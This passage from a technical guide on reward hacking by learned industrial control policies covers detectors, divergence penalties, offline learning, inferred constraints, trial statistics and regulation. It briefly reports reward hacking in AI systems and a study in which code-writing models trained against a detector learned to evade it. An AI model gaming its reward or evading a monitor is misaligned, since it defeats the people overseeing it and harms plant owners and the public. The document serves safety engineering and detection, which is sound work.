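No detector works in every case. For the omitted political cost, the averages perform close to guessing but the range does well, perhaps because the bad policies differed from the trusted one only at a few decisive moments. However, an engineer would have to choose the measure before knowing what was missing. The samples are also very small. Six problematic and seven acceptable policies make 42 pairs, so 88.1% means 37 pairs in the right order, and one more mistake would lower the score by over two percentage points. One of the researchers labelled the policies and left out the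 ambiguous ones, which made the task easier than it would be in a plant.

This method is harder to use in a plant that was run by operators instead of a set of rules. Engineers can calculate what the rules would have done in any state, but to estimate what operators would have done, they have to fit a model to the operators' past actions. That model is least reliable in states the operators never entered, which are also the states where the comparison matters most.

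### Later detectors and their limits

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) tested a larger set of detectors on games, simulated robots and simple navigation tasks. "Reward hacking" means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Three experts labelled 2,156 runs and found reward hacking in 21.3%. The combined detectors caught 81.7% of the hacked runs, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct.

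These figures don't apply to an omitted objective. The two detectors that contributed most compare the written reward with a measurement of the true objective, and a plant that had such a measurement could put it in the reward. General anomaly detectors, which don't need that measurement, did worse. The best of them, a neural network trained on normal runs, caught 67% of the hacked runs, and 72% of its alarms were correct. The share of correct alarms depends on how common the problem is. If only 2% of a plant's days were harmful and the detector's error rates stayed the same, it would raise about five false alarms for every correct one.

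Better detectors can't fully remove this weakness. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which concerns language models trained against an automatic checker, proves that no deterministic monitor can guarantee correct detection from the training record alone. The proof compares two situations with identical records, only one of which contains reward hacking. The monitor must give the same answer in both, so it is wrong in one. Similarly, two plants could produce the same logs while a pump wears out in only one of them. A trusted policy helps because it adds someone's judgement that its behaviour is acceptable, which the logs don't contain.

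Pan and colleagues suggest adding a detector to the training objective, but warn that the policy would then be optimised against it. *HackTrace* (2026) reports that, in AI systems that write code, training with a penalty from a detector based on the output's wording produced policies that evaded the detector. A detector based on the network's internal activity kept working when used the same way. It is unclear whether this would hold for a setpoint policy, so plant engineers should keep at least one detector out of training.

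### A penalty for leaving past behaviour

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) build the comparison into training and prove what it guarantees. They start from a reference policy, which in a plant would be the incumbent controller or a model of it. A written reward is a reasonable stand-in for the true one if the two are positively correlated over the states and actions the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the written reward achieves less true reward than the reference policy.

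The one-pump plant, whose written reward leaves out pump wear, fits this definition. More flow generally meant more value at the incumbent's moderate flows, but not at the learned policy's flow of 8.

The proof compares how policies spend their time. A policy's occupancy measure, $\mu(s,a)$, is the share of time it spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps counting for less. The chi-squared divergence measures how far the new policy's occupancy $\mu_\pi$ is from the reference policy's, $\mu_0$:

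$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\left(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_0(s,a)\right)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)}$$

Let $\Delta_{\text{written}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be the new policy's gains in average written and true reward over the reference policy. Each is measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rewards, then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\Delta_{\text{written}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

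Part of the written reward follows the true reward, and the rest, with variance $1-\rho^2$, is unrelated to it under past operation. A policy can raise its score by exploiting the unrelated part, but only by at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$. Any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

### The bound in the one-pump plant

Suppose the incumbent varies the flow between 2, 4 and 6, and engineers consider two new policies.

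| Flow | True value | Incumbent, share of time | Cautious policy | Bold policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 25% | 5% | 0% |
| 4 | 2.4 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 6 | 2.4 | 25% | 45% | 100% |

Under the incumbent policy, the flow averages 4 with a standard deviation of 1.41, and the true value averages 2.2 with a standard deviation of 0.35. Their correlation is 0.82.

The cautious policy raises the average flow to 4.8, a written gain of 0.57 standard deviations. Its divergence is $0.2^2/0.25+0.2^2/0.25=0.32$, so the term to subtract is $\sqrt{0.333\times0.32}=0.33$. The guaranteed gain is then $(0.57-0.33)/0.82=0.29$ standard deviations, or 0.10 in true value, compared with an actual gain of 0.16. For the bold policy, the divergence is 3, and the guaranteed gain is 0.18, compared with an actual gain of 0.20.

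A policy that runs at a flow of 8, the most the constraint filter allows, has no guarantee. The incumbent never used that flow, so the divergence is infinite.

These calculations used the true value of $\rho$, which engineers would not know in practice. If they could justify a correlation of only 0.5, the bound for the bold policy would fall to −0.17 standard deviations and no longer rule out harm. They could roughly estimate $\rho$ by having experts score a sample of logged days, much as the facility managers judged situations in the cooling trials, and correlating the scores with the reward. The estimate would cover only concerns that the experts can see in the data.

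The result also depends on what the state includes. A new policy could spend the same share of time at each flow as the incumbent but switch between them every minute instead of once a day. If the state contains only the current flow, the divergence is zero, yet the valves wear much faster. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the true reward depends only on the recorded state and action. Engineers who worry about valve movement need to include the previous setpoint in the state.

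### Why comparing actions is not enough

Most methods that keep a policy close to a reference penalise differences in actions because these are easier to calculate. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that such a penalty alone can't guarantee an improvement in true reward, because small differences in action can add up to a very different state. In their insulin task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

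Sludge in a treatment plant could build up in the same way. Suppose operators remove 100 kg a day on average, with a standard deviation of 20 kg, and a new policy removes 98 kg. The difference is a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to notice on any one day. If nothing else changes, the tanks hold an extra 200 kg after 100 days. Comparing occupancy would show the build-up if the state includes the amount of sludge.

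The choice of divergence matters too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a language model can exploit a rare flaw while barely affecting the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual penalty in that field. Suppose the incumbent policy spent 0.1% of its time in some state and the new policy spends 5% there. The KL divergence is about 0.15, whereas the chi-squared divergence is 2.4, so a chi-squared penalty discourages such a shift much more strongly.

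Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty on three of the tasks Pan and colleagues used, a language model, and a small grid world. For the insulin task, they swapped the rewards, making the patient's health the true reward and the cost of insulin the written one. They estimated the divergence with a second neural network trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. The table shows true rewards for chi-squared penalties, and values closer to zero are better.

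| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Policies trained without a penalty did much worse than the reference policy in all three tasks. Those trained with the occupancy penalty beat the reference in every task, while those trained with the action penalty beat it only in traffic. The insulin task is the closest to process control, since its reference policy imitates a PID controller.

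These results use the best penalty strength in each case, which required the true reward to find. In the traffic task, a penalty a quarter as strong as the best one gave −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty. An engineer who doesn't know the omitted objective can't tune the strength this way. The theory suggests multiplying the square root of the divergence by $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the written reward, but that again requires an estimate of $\rho$. A penalty that is too strong is safer than one that is too weak, but it gives up more of the gain.

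Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider the earlier method's worst-case guarantee weak. They instead train against the worst true reward that is consistent with the assumed correlation, which gives

$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\ \ge\ \rho\,\Delta_{\text{written}}-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\Delta_{\text{written}}^2}$$

For the cautious pump policy, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.10 to 0.16, equal to the actual gain. The match is that close only because the example has just three flows. In five test environments, their policies had better worst-case rewards than the earlier method's.

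One version of their method may be especially useful to an assessor. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it reports the weights under which the policy would do worst. If the features were starts, valve travel and peak temperature, a large weight on valve travel would show that the policy does worst when valve travel matters a lot to the true reward. Someone still has to list the features. Liu and colleagues also point out that the correlation does not restrict rewards in states that the reference policy never visited.

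### Learning from plant logs

Offline reinforcement learning can keep a policy near past operation without an explicit reference policy, because it usually penalises actions that are rare or missing in the plant's logs. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this can compensate for a bad reward. In one test, they took a simulated one-legged robot that was meant to hop forward without falling, and replaced its reward with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true reward. The resulting policies often outperformed those that had produced the data, and the robot fell less.

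They attribute this to the penalty, which pushes the learner to stay within the logged data over the long term. If every way of staying there is acceptable, a faulty reward does little damage. In a plant whose logs contain only careful operation, the penalty would protect concerns that nobody listed.

The same theory predicts that the protection can weaken with broader data, which Li and colleagues warn can make offline learning more sensitive to a faulty reward. Plant logs include start-ups, upsets and equipment tests, and the learner may treat all of them as acceptable ways to keep operating. Engineers also make small, deliberate changes to learn the effect of each setting, and data from these changes has the same drawback. Engineers should therefore label such periods and, where possible, use them to model the plant but not to define acceptable operation.

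How much time a policy spends in a state matters, as well as whether that state appears in the logs. In the earlier example, the temperature was above 88 °C for 1% of hours. A method that checks only whether the logs contain such hours would let a policy keep the temperature above 88 °C for 70% of hours. The chi-squared divergence for a change from 1% to 70% is about 48, so a penalty on occupancy divergence would strongly discourage it.

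In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) used offline learning at industrial scale to train policies for coal-fired power stations in China. The training data covered one to two years of logs, with one or two million records per generating unit. The policies recommend settings for fuel, air and other controls, combined into 30 to 50 actions. The reward weights combustion efficiency at 0.8 and lower nitrogen oxides at 0.2, and separate constraints cover variables such as load, internal pressure and temperature.

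The team fitted a simulator to the logs, then trained the policy on a mixture of real and simulated data. They discarded simulated steps where small changes to the simulator's input changed its prediction too much, and reduced the reward for remaining steps that were unlike anything common in the logs. The policy could go somewhat beyond past operation where the simulator seemed reliable.

In tests at two stations, operators applied the recommendations by hand for roughly one to two hours. Efficiency rose by up to 0.3 to 0.65 percentage points, and nitrogen oxides stayed about level or fell. The tests compared each unit with its own starting point, without a parallel run under the old practice, and were far too short to reveal slow damage. At one station the oxygen in the flue gas fell, which the team counts as a sign of better combustion. But too little oxygen near a boiler's walls can also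 speed up corrosion of the tubes. Nobody has reported such corrosion from the tests, but neither the reward nor the constraints that Zhan and colleagues name include it.

The project also shows that reference data can become outdated. The team left out very old data because equipment had changed or deteriorated, and designed the system to be retrained every few months on new data. Once operators follow the recommendations, retraining could gradually shift the accepted region, as refitting does with a monitor. Engineers should therefore keep a fixed set of the older logs for comparison.

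### Inferring hidden limits from what operators avoided

Inverse constraint learning tries to recover the constraint that past operation respected, whereas a penalty only keeps the policy near past behaviour. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which assumes that the experts were maximising a known reward within an unknown constraint. An inner step trains a policy to maximise that reward under the current guess at the constraint. An outer step then adjusts the guess to separate the states this policy visits from those the experts visited. The two steps repeat until the policy behaves like the experts.

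Suppose the one-pump plant's operators were paid for flow and had a listed limit of 8, but never went above 5.

1. With no other constraint, the trained policy runs at 8. The outer step has to separate 8 from the operators' flows of up to 5, and puts a limit halfway between, at 6.5.
2. The retrained policy runs at 6.5, which the operators also avoided, so the limit moves to 5.75.
3. Further rounds give 5.38 and 5.19, and the limit approaches 5.

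The method yields a limit that protects the pump, even though the records don't include wear. It doesn't show why the operators stopped at 5, and that limit may not apply to a new pump.

With more variables, several limits usually fit the same logs. If operators never combined a high temperature with a low flow, they may have been protecting a heat exchanger from fouling or keeping a temperature difference small. These two explanations lead to different limits in conditions the operators never faced.

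Variants relax some of the assumptions. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) covers limits that experts respect on average but not at every moment, which suits a limit on the number of starts over a period. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (2023) avoids some of the repeated trial and error by looking for constraints under which the experts' behaviour comes closest to meeting the mathematical conditions for an optimum.

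Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger (2018), in *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task*, inferred the objective and the constraints together from recordings of people moving objects by hand. They used Lagrange multipliers, which are positive only where a constraint limits the result. A model with limits on shoulder movement predicted individual movements with low error. This small test is useful because the method did not need to be given the shoulder limits in advance.

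*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reviews many such methods, but there seems to be no published test of them on a process plant. For now, an inferred limit is best treated as a candidate for experts to review, with a question such as "Why did you never run above 5 when more flow would have been more profitable?"

### Concern, habit and gaps in the logs

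In some plants, past operation did not protect the missing objective at all, as with nitrous oxide at the Danish wastewater works. Operators also can't guard against a problem they can't see, such as the thinning pipe at Richmond. A policy kept close to past operation at these plants would continue the harm.

Engineers can check whether operators responded to the concern. If bearing vibration rose on 45 occasions and operators reduced the flow within an hour on 40 of them, they were probably protecting the pump. If the flow stayed the same, its usual level is weak evidence that operators were protecting the pump, even if that level happens to put little stress on the bearings.

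The logs must also cover the conditions in which the concern matters, so the number of relevant occasions is more informative than the total length of the record. Two years of data may contain only a few severe storms, or none of next year's feedstock. Suppose the logs contain 30 very hot days and operators kept the flow low on all of them. If the days are independent, this is still consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with operators tolerating high flow on almost one very hot day in ten.

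The hardest part of using past operation as a reference is telling whether operators avoided something for a reason or from habit. Zhan and colleagues describe the strategies in their power-station logs as "stereotyped" and wanted the policy to go beyond them. At Yokkaichi, the learned controller saved steam with valve movements that were new to the operators. A strong penalty for unfamiliar behaviour might have prevented that saving.

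A low flow shows restraint only if operators had the opportunity and incentive to run higher. If demand never exceeded 5, inverse constraint learning would wrongly infer a limit from the lack of demand. Differences between shifts can help. If one crew regularly ran at 6 and the others stopped at 5, engineers can ask the crews why and compare what happened afterwards. If the shifts that ran at 6 had no immediate trouble, that would rule out a sudden hazard but not slow wear, especially if all the crews shared the same pump.

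An operator's reason for a limit can be good at first and later stop applying. Operators may keep following a limit that protected a fragile seal long after the seal has been replaced, and the logs will look the same before and after the replacement.

### What staying close costs

In experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, training with the occupancy penalty kept about 84% of the improvement over the reference policy that training on the true reward achieved in the traffic task, and 86% in the insulin task, but only 11% in the epidemic task. The difference probably depends on how far the best policy lies from the old one. A policy can improve a lot while staying close to past operation if that operation already included good choices but used them too rarely, whereas the penalty blocks most of the gain if nobody had tried the best strategy.

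Owners rarely buy a learned controller to reproduce what they already have, so a uniform penalty on every variable will be hard to defend for long. Relaxing it selectively makes more sense. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if rewards depend only on the state, the divergence can be calculated over states alone, without actions. By the same reasoning, engineers can leave out a variable if they are confident that its value does not directly affect anything the owner or the public cares about. They would keep the penalty on any other variables it might affect.

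For example, experts might agree that a particular fan's speed doesn't matter in itself, but that its energy use, starts and effect on temperature do. The policy could then use unfamiliar fan speeds without penalty as long as the other three stayed near their old pattern. If the experts were wrong and one speed made the ductwork resonate, the penalty would no longer discourage that speed.

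## Trial running and deciding whether to keep the controller

A trial on the real plant shows how the equipment, the product and the neighbouring units respond to the new policy, which logs and simulators can only suggest. Engineers usually widen the policy's authority gradually. It first gives advice, then controls the plant under supervision, then takes turns with the incumbent controller, and finally runs unattended. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with agencies from six other countries, advises operators to finish sufficient testing on non-production systems before any of this begins. ("Operational technology" means the computers that run physical equipment.)

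### What to record at each stage

The project team will already watch the quantities in the reward. People outside the project should report on the other quantities, because they have no stake in the saving and often notice trouble first.

| Stage | What to record besides the reward | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Suggestions that operators rejected, with reasons | Control-room operators |
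| Supervised control | Operator interventions, valve travel, starts, product tests | Operators, maintenance, laboratory |
| Alternating periods | Emissions, product quality, changes in feed to the next unit | Environmental staff, laboratory, downstream operators |
| Unattended running | Repairs, inspection readings, permit totals, downstream losses | Maintenance, inspectors, environmental staff, downstream operators |

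The rejected suggestions are the most useful product of the advice stage. An operator who refuses a setpoint because "the dryer can't take it" has named an objective missing from the reward. But the plant's data will include only the results of suggestions that operators accepted, so they will make the policy look better than it is. Engineers can run the rejected suggestions through a simulator to see what would have happened.

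Supervision has a similar effect. If an operator steps in before a pump is damaged, the trial records no damage, so engineers should count each intervention as a possible failure of the unattended policy. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. The first supervised runs should therefore be short and happen while experienced staff are on site.

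Alternating the two controllers gives a fair comparison only if each period is long enough for the plant to respond. The cooling trials switched every day, which suits energy use but would hide a slower effect. Suppose a quantity covers 63% of the distance to its new level in $\tau$ days, and each controller runs for $T$ days at a time. If engineers compare the averages of the two sets of periods, the share of the true long-run difference that they find is

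$$1-\frac{2\tau}{T}\tanh\!\left(\frac{T}{2\tau}\right)$$

where $\tanh$ is the hyperbolic tangent. With $\tau=2$ days, daily switching reveals only 2% of the difference. Weekly switching reveals 46%, and four-week periods reveal 86%. Discarding the first few days of each long period would recover most of the rest. An assessor who reads that an alternating trial found no change in some quantity should ask how quickly that quantity responds.

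During unattended running, reports should arrive on fixed dates even when there is nothing to report, because otherwise a lack of reports may only mean that nobody checked. It also helps if laboratory staff don't know which controller was running when a sample was produced.

### Why short trials miss slow harm

Damage from repeated starts, stops and load changes, which power engineers call cycling, can appear late. A report from NREL, the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, explains that critical parts of a cycled power plant eventually start to fail, though not immediately. In Power Magazine, consultants attribute 60 to 80% of all power plant failures to cycling, based on their own experience, and say the costs arrive years after the damage. A three-day test like the one at Darmstadt can't detect these delayed effects, and even a year-long test may not.

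Suppose a group of machines fails 4 times a year under the current controller, and a new policy raises the rate to 6 times a year. If failures occur independently at a steady rate, the number in $T$ years follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The average count is therefore $4T$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4T}$ under the current controller, and $6T$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{6T}$ under the new policy.

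Engineers want at most a 5% chance of blaming a harmless policy. Using the normal approximation, they raise an alarm if the count exceeds $4T+1.645\sqrt{4T}$. They also want an 80% chance of catching the harmful policy, so this threshold has to lie 0.842 standard deviations below the new average:

$$4T+1.645\sqrt{4T}=6T-0.842\sqrt{6T}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt T$ and rearranging gives

$$2\sqrt T=1.645\times 2+0.842\times 2.449=5.35$$

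so $T$ is about 7.2 years. By then the old rate would have produced about 29 failures and the new one 43, with the threshold at 37. Larger increases show up much sooner.

| Failures a year under the new policy (4 under the old) | Years of data needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 27 |
| 6 | 7.2 |
| 8 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 0.6 |

In a three-month trial, engineers would expect one failure at the old rate. To keep false alarms below 5%, they would have to wait for at least four before blaming the new policy. A policy that causes six failures a year would reach four during the trial only about 7% of the time. A trial with no failures also proves little, because it is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with 12 failures a year.

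The seven-year figure is also optimistic because it assumes that engineers know the old rate exactly, whereas ten years of records would contain only about 40 failures. Allowing for that uncertainty raises the wait to roughly 20 years. If both controllers start with no records, each needs 15.5 years, according to a formula for comparing disease rates in two groups from *Sample size calculation for multicentre efficacy trials of blood-stage malaria antigens*, adapted to a one-sided test. The seven-year figure also assumes that the failure rate jumps on the first day, but wear has to build up first.

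An owner with ten similar groups of machines under the same policy would see ten times as many failures in the same period, which would cut the 7.2 years to about nine months. Few plants have that many groups, and a vendor with many customers is better placed to pool the data.

### Leading indicators and how they mislead

Since nobody will wait seven years, the decision has to rest on leading indicators, which are quantities that change well before anything breaks. If a compressor starts 4 times a day under the old controller and 6 times a day under the new one, the same formula gives a trial of 7.2 days instead of 7.2 years.

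That speed is useful only if the indicator leads to the harm. There is some evidence that starts do. Lefton and Besuner, in *The Cost of Cycling Coal Fired Power Plants*, plot the cumulative number of tube leaks in a 600-megawatt unit against its starts. They work for APTECH, the consultancy whose data also appear in the NREL report and the magazine article, so the three sources are not independent.

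Even a well-founded count of starts can be a poor measure of damage. Engineers distinguish cold, warm and hot starts by how far the machine has cooled, and a cold start usually strains thick metal parts more than a hot one. A policy that replaces three hot starts with two cold ones lowers the count but may increase the damage. A policy could also avoid stops by swinging the load up and down, which causes wear without adding a start. According to NREL, how soon the harm appears depends partly on existing damage from creep, the gradual deformation of hot metal under stress. An old boiler may therefore fail after a change in cycling that a new one would survive.

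Valve travel, the total distance a valve moves, responds within hours. But many plants record the position the controller requested, so if the valve sticks, the recorded travel can rise while the valve barely moves. Data storage can also hide real movement. If a valve opens by 5% and closes again every ten minutes, hourly readings taken at the same point in the cycle show no movement. Some data systems also discard changes below a set size, which would hide thousands of tiny adjustments by a policy. Engineers should calculate travel from the fastest raw signal available and compare it with a position sensor on the valve. Total travel can also miss erosion, because a valve held almost closed against a high pressure may wear quickly without moving.

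Inspection readings are more persuasive because they measure the damage itself, but they are often imprecise. Suppose a pipe wall loses 0.10 mm a year under the old controller and 0.15 mm under the new one, and each thickness reading has a random error of 0.1 mm (one standard deviation). Engineers comparing one reading before with one after would again need about seven years to detect the extra loss with the same 5% and 80% chances. Averaging 20 measurement points would reduce this to about a year and a half, provided the errors are independent and the pipe corrodes evenly, which the Richmond pipe did not.

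These indicators have different errors, so a change in two of them is stronger evidence than a large change in one. Before the trial, the engineers should write down which values would end it. Otherwise someone can explain away each bad result, particularly when the energy savings are good.

### A statistical test for approving a policy

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more formal way to decide. The method tests a trained policy in a simulator and returns one of three answers: deploy, refuse or abstain. When it abstains, a conventional controller runs the plant.

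The owner first specifies a "deployment contract". This sets out the mix of conditions that the policy must handle, including noisy sensors, delays and drift, along with the highest acceptable probability of failure, which is 5% in the tests. Each simulated run receives a score

$$f=1-\left(0.5\,v+0.3\,c+0.2\,\frac{t}{H}\right)$$

where $v$ is the rate of limit violations, $c$ measures how bad the worst outcomes are, $t$ is the time taken to recover and $H$ is the length of the run. A run fails if $f$ is below 0.8, and a policy is unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of the contract's conditions.

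To save simulation time, the method concentrates on conditions near the boundary between passing and failing, especially those that the contract makes likely. It needed about 152 runs per policy, compared with 185 to 320 for three alternatives. A neural network turns the results into a predicted risk $\hat p$. The researchers then check the network against 500 other policies whose safety they have measured separately, and use its underestimates to set a safety margin $q$. The rule is

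$$\text{deploy if }\hat p+q\le 0.05,\qquad \text{refuse if }\hat p>0.05,\qquad \text{otherwise abstain}$$

With a margin of 0.01, for example, the method approves a policy with a predicted risk of 0.03, abstains at 0.045 and refuses at 0.07.

Jang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated papermaking line and on the Tennessee Eastman process. On average, 4.4% of the policies it approved were unsafe, against 8.6% for the best baseline in the main comparison. It gave a definite answer for 88.6% of policies and abstained on the rest. The lead is smaller when every method has to decide on 85% of policies, with an error rate of 4.8% against 7.2% for a rival that the main comparison leaves out. Removing the option to abstain raised the method's error rate to 16.4%.

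The mathematical guarantee is looser than these results. It limits policies that are both approved and unsafe to at most 10% of all policies examined. If the method examined 100 policies and approved 30, the guarantee would allow up to 10 of those 30 to be unsafe. It also requires the new policy to come from the same kind of training as the 500 used for checking, without selection. An owner who trains fifty policies and submits the best one doesn't meet this condition. Real operation also has to match the contract. When conditions differed from the contract by 30%, the error rate rose to 19.4%, although regular recalibration brought the rate down to 9.2%. Jang and colleagues therefore recommend running the policy in shadow mode as well.

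The formula for $f$ doesn't measure omitted objectives, because all three of its terms concern listed limits. In the papermaking test, those limits were on the paper's weight per unit area and its moisture. Two policies that hold both equally well get the same score, even if one moves the steam valve ten times as far. More simulations or a larger safety margin wouldn't help.

Engineers could add a wear term to the score if the simulator calculates wear. But a papermaking run lasts eight hours and a Tennessee Eastman run two days, which is too short for most wear to show unless the simulator projects it forward. The score's weights would also let a policy pass while violating limits at a rate of 40% if the other two terms were zero, though in practice those terms would probably rise as well.

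The method is useful within its scope, and an assessor should prefer a tested approval rule to an engineer's impression of simulated runs. The certificate should list the terms in the score on its first page, so that readers don't mistake "safe to deploy" for a judgement about the pump.

### What to do after an alarm

If an alarm suggests fast damage or a threat to safety, the operator should switch to the fallback controller at once, without first proving that the policy is at fault. Slower changes can wait for a review. CISA advises plants to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control and to include ways of bypassing the AI in their incident plans.

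The fallback has to work for as long as the investigation lasts, and finding the cause of an odd wear pattern could easily take two weeks. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. If possible, the plant should therefore keep the incumbent controller installed and run it regularly, which also gives fresh data for comparison.

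Returning to the fallback helps show whether the policy was causing a problem. If valve reversals drop to their old level within a day, the policy was probably causing them. If they continue, the engineers should suspect the valve, a sensor or the feed. Existing wear will remain, so they need to watch how fast new wear occurs. They also need a timestamped log of the policy's inputs and outputs, as CISA recommends, and a record of which version was running.

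Once engineers know the cause, they can add a limit or a reward term and retrain. They then need to repeat the full search for omitted variables, because the new policy may earn reward by exploiting another variable that nobody has listed.

Suppose a plant can sell 10 extra tonnes a day. A policy can make them by running the reactor hotter or by shortening a washing step. Running hotter earns €50 a tonne but causes €30 of catalyst wear. Shortening the wash earns €40 a tonne but adds €60 to the next unit's cost of removing impurities. The reward includes neither of these costs.

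| What the engineers have added | How the policy makes the extra tonnes | Written reward per day | True value per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Hotter reactor | €500 | €200 |
| Catalyst cost | Shorter washing | €400 | −€200 |
| Both costs | Hotter reactor | €200 | €200 |

The first correction is accurate and stops the catalyst alarm, but it leaves the plant worse off than before because the policy now harms the next unit. After the second correction, the policy returns to its original behaviour, which was already profitable. A ban on hotter running would also have pushed the policy towards shorter washing.

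There seems to be no published record of how often this happens in working plants, but the example suggests two precautions. Before retraining, engineers can ask how else the policy could earn the reward it is about to lose. Afterwards, they should send the new version back through the trial stages, perhaps more quickly.

### What rules and guidance require

CISA's voluntary guidance is the official text closest to this subject. It recommends staged testing, fallback thresholds, and regular performance reviews with vendors and operators. It also recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, which is hard to reconcile with fully unattended operation. Its thresholds concern performance and safety, so a plant could follow the guidance closely and still not track pump wear.

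Sheh and Stanley's *Concept Note* (2026) announced in April that the US standards institute NIST was starting work on a risk profile for AI in critical infrastructure. The profile will address fail-safe operation and testing. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) already requires a risk assessment for any use of AI that affects health and safety at work, and plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27.

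Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the European Union has postponed the start of duties for many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to the law firm DLA Piper, these include many systems in critical infrastructure, while duties for safety components of products under certain EU product laws will start on 2 August 2028. A control policy that only saves energy and is backed by separate interlocks may not count as high-risk.

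The strongest existing requirement for many US plants is an Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule that does not mention AI. It requires plants with highly hazardous chemicals to follow a written procedure, called management of change, before they alter a process, its technology or its equipment. The procedure must cover the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last and who authorises it. Affected operators and maintenance workers must receive training before start-up. J. J. Keller's *Management of change* (2024) sets out a nearly identical rule under the federal Risk Management Program.

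OSHA's accompanying nonbinding guidance counts "computer program revisions" as changes. That would naturally include installing a learned policy, and arguably installing each retrained version. ISACA's *Effective Change Management to Mitigate AI Risks* warns that retraining may change a model's behavior without clear documentation, so it makes sense to review retrained versions.

These rules have two gaps for objectives missing from the reward. The required review covers safety and health, so greenhouse gases, product quality and ordinary wear can fall outside it. The guidance also lets operators run the plant as they like within established limits. That suits a person who makes a few adjustments per shift, but a controller could hold the plant at the edge of its limits for a year without any single setpoint triggering a review. A plant can close this second gap by treating a sustained shift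 in operation as a change that requires review, even if every reading is within limits.

The guidance on temporary changes is a good model for the final decision. OSHA advises setting a time limit, because temporary changes otherwise tend to become permanent, and using the procedure to make sure that the plant returns to its original condition afterwards. An owner can approve a learned controller on the same terms, for example until the next major inspection, after which the approval lapses unless someone renews it based on the evidence collected in the meantime. OSHA suggests that the operations, maintenance and safety departments approve complex changes. For a learned controller, the owner should also get approval from the laboratory, the environmental staff and the operators of the next unit.
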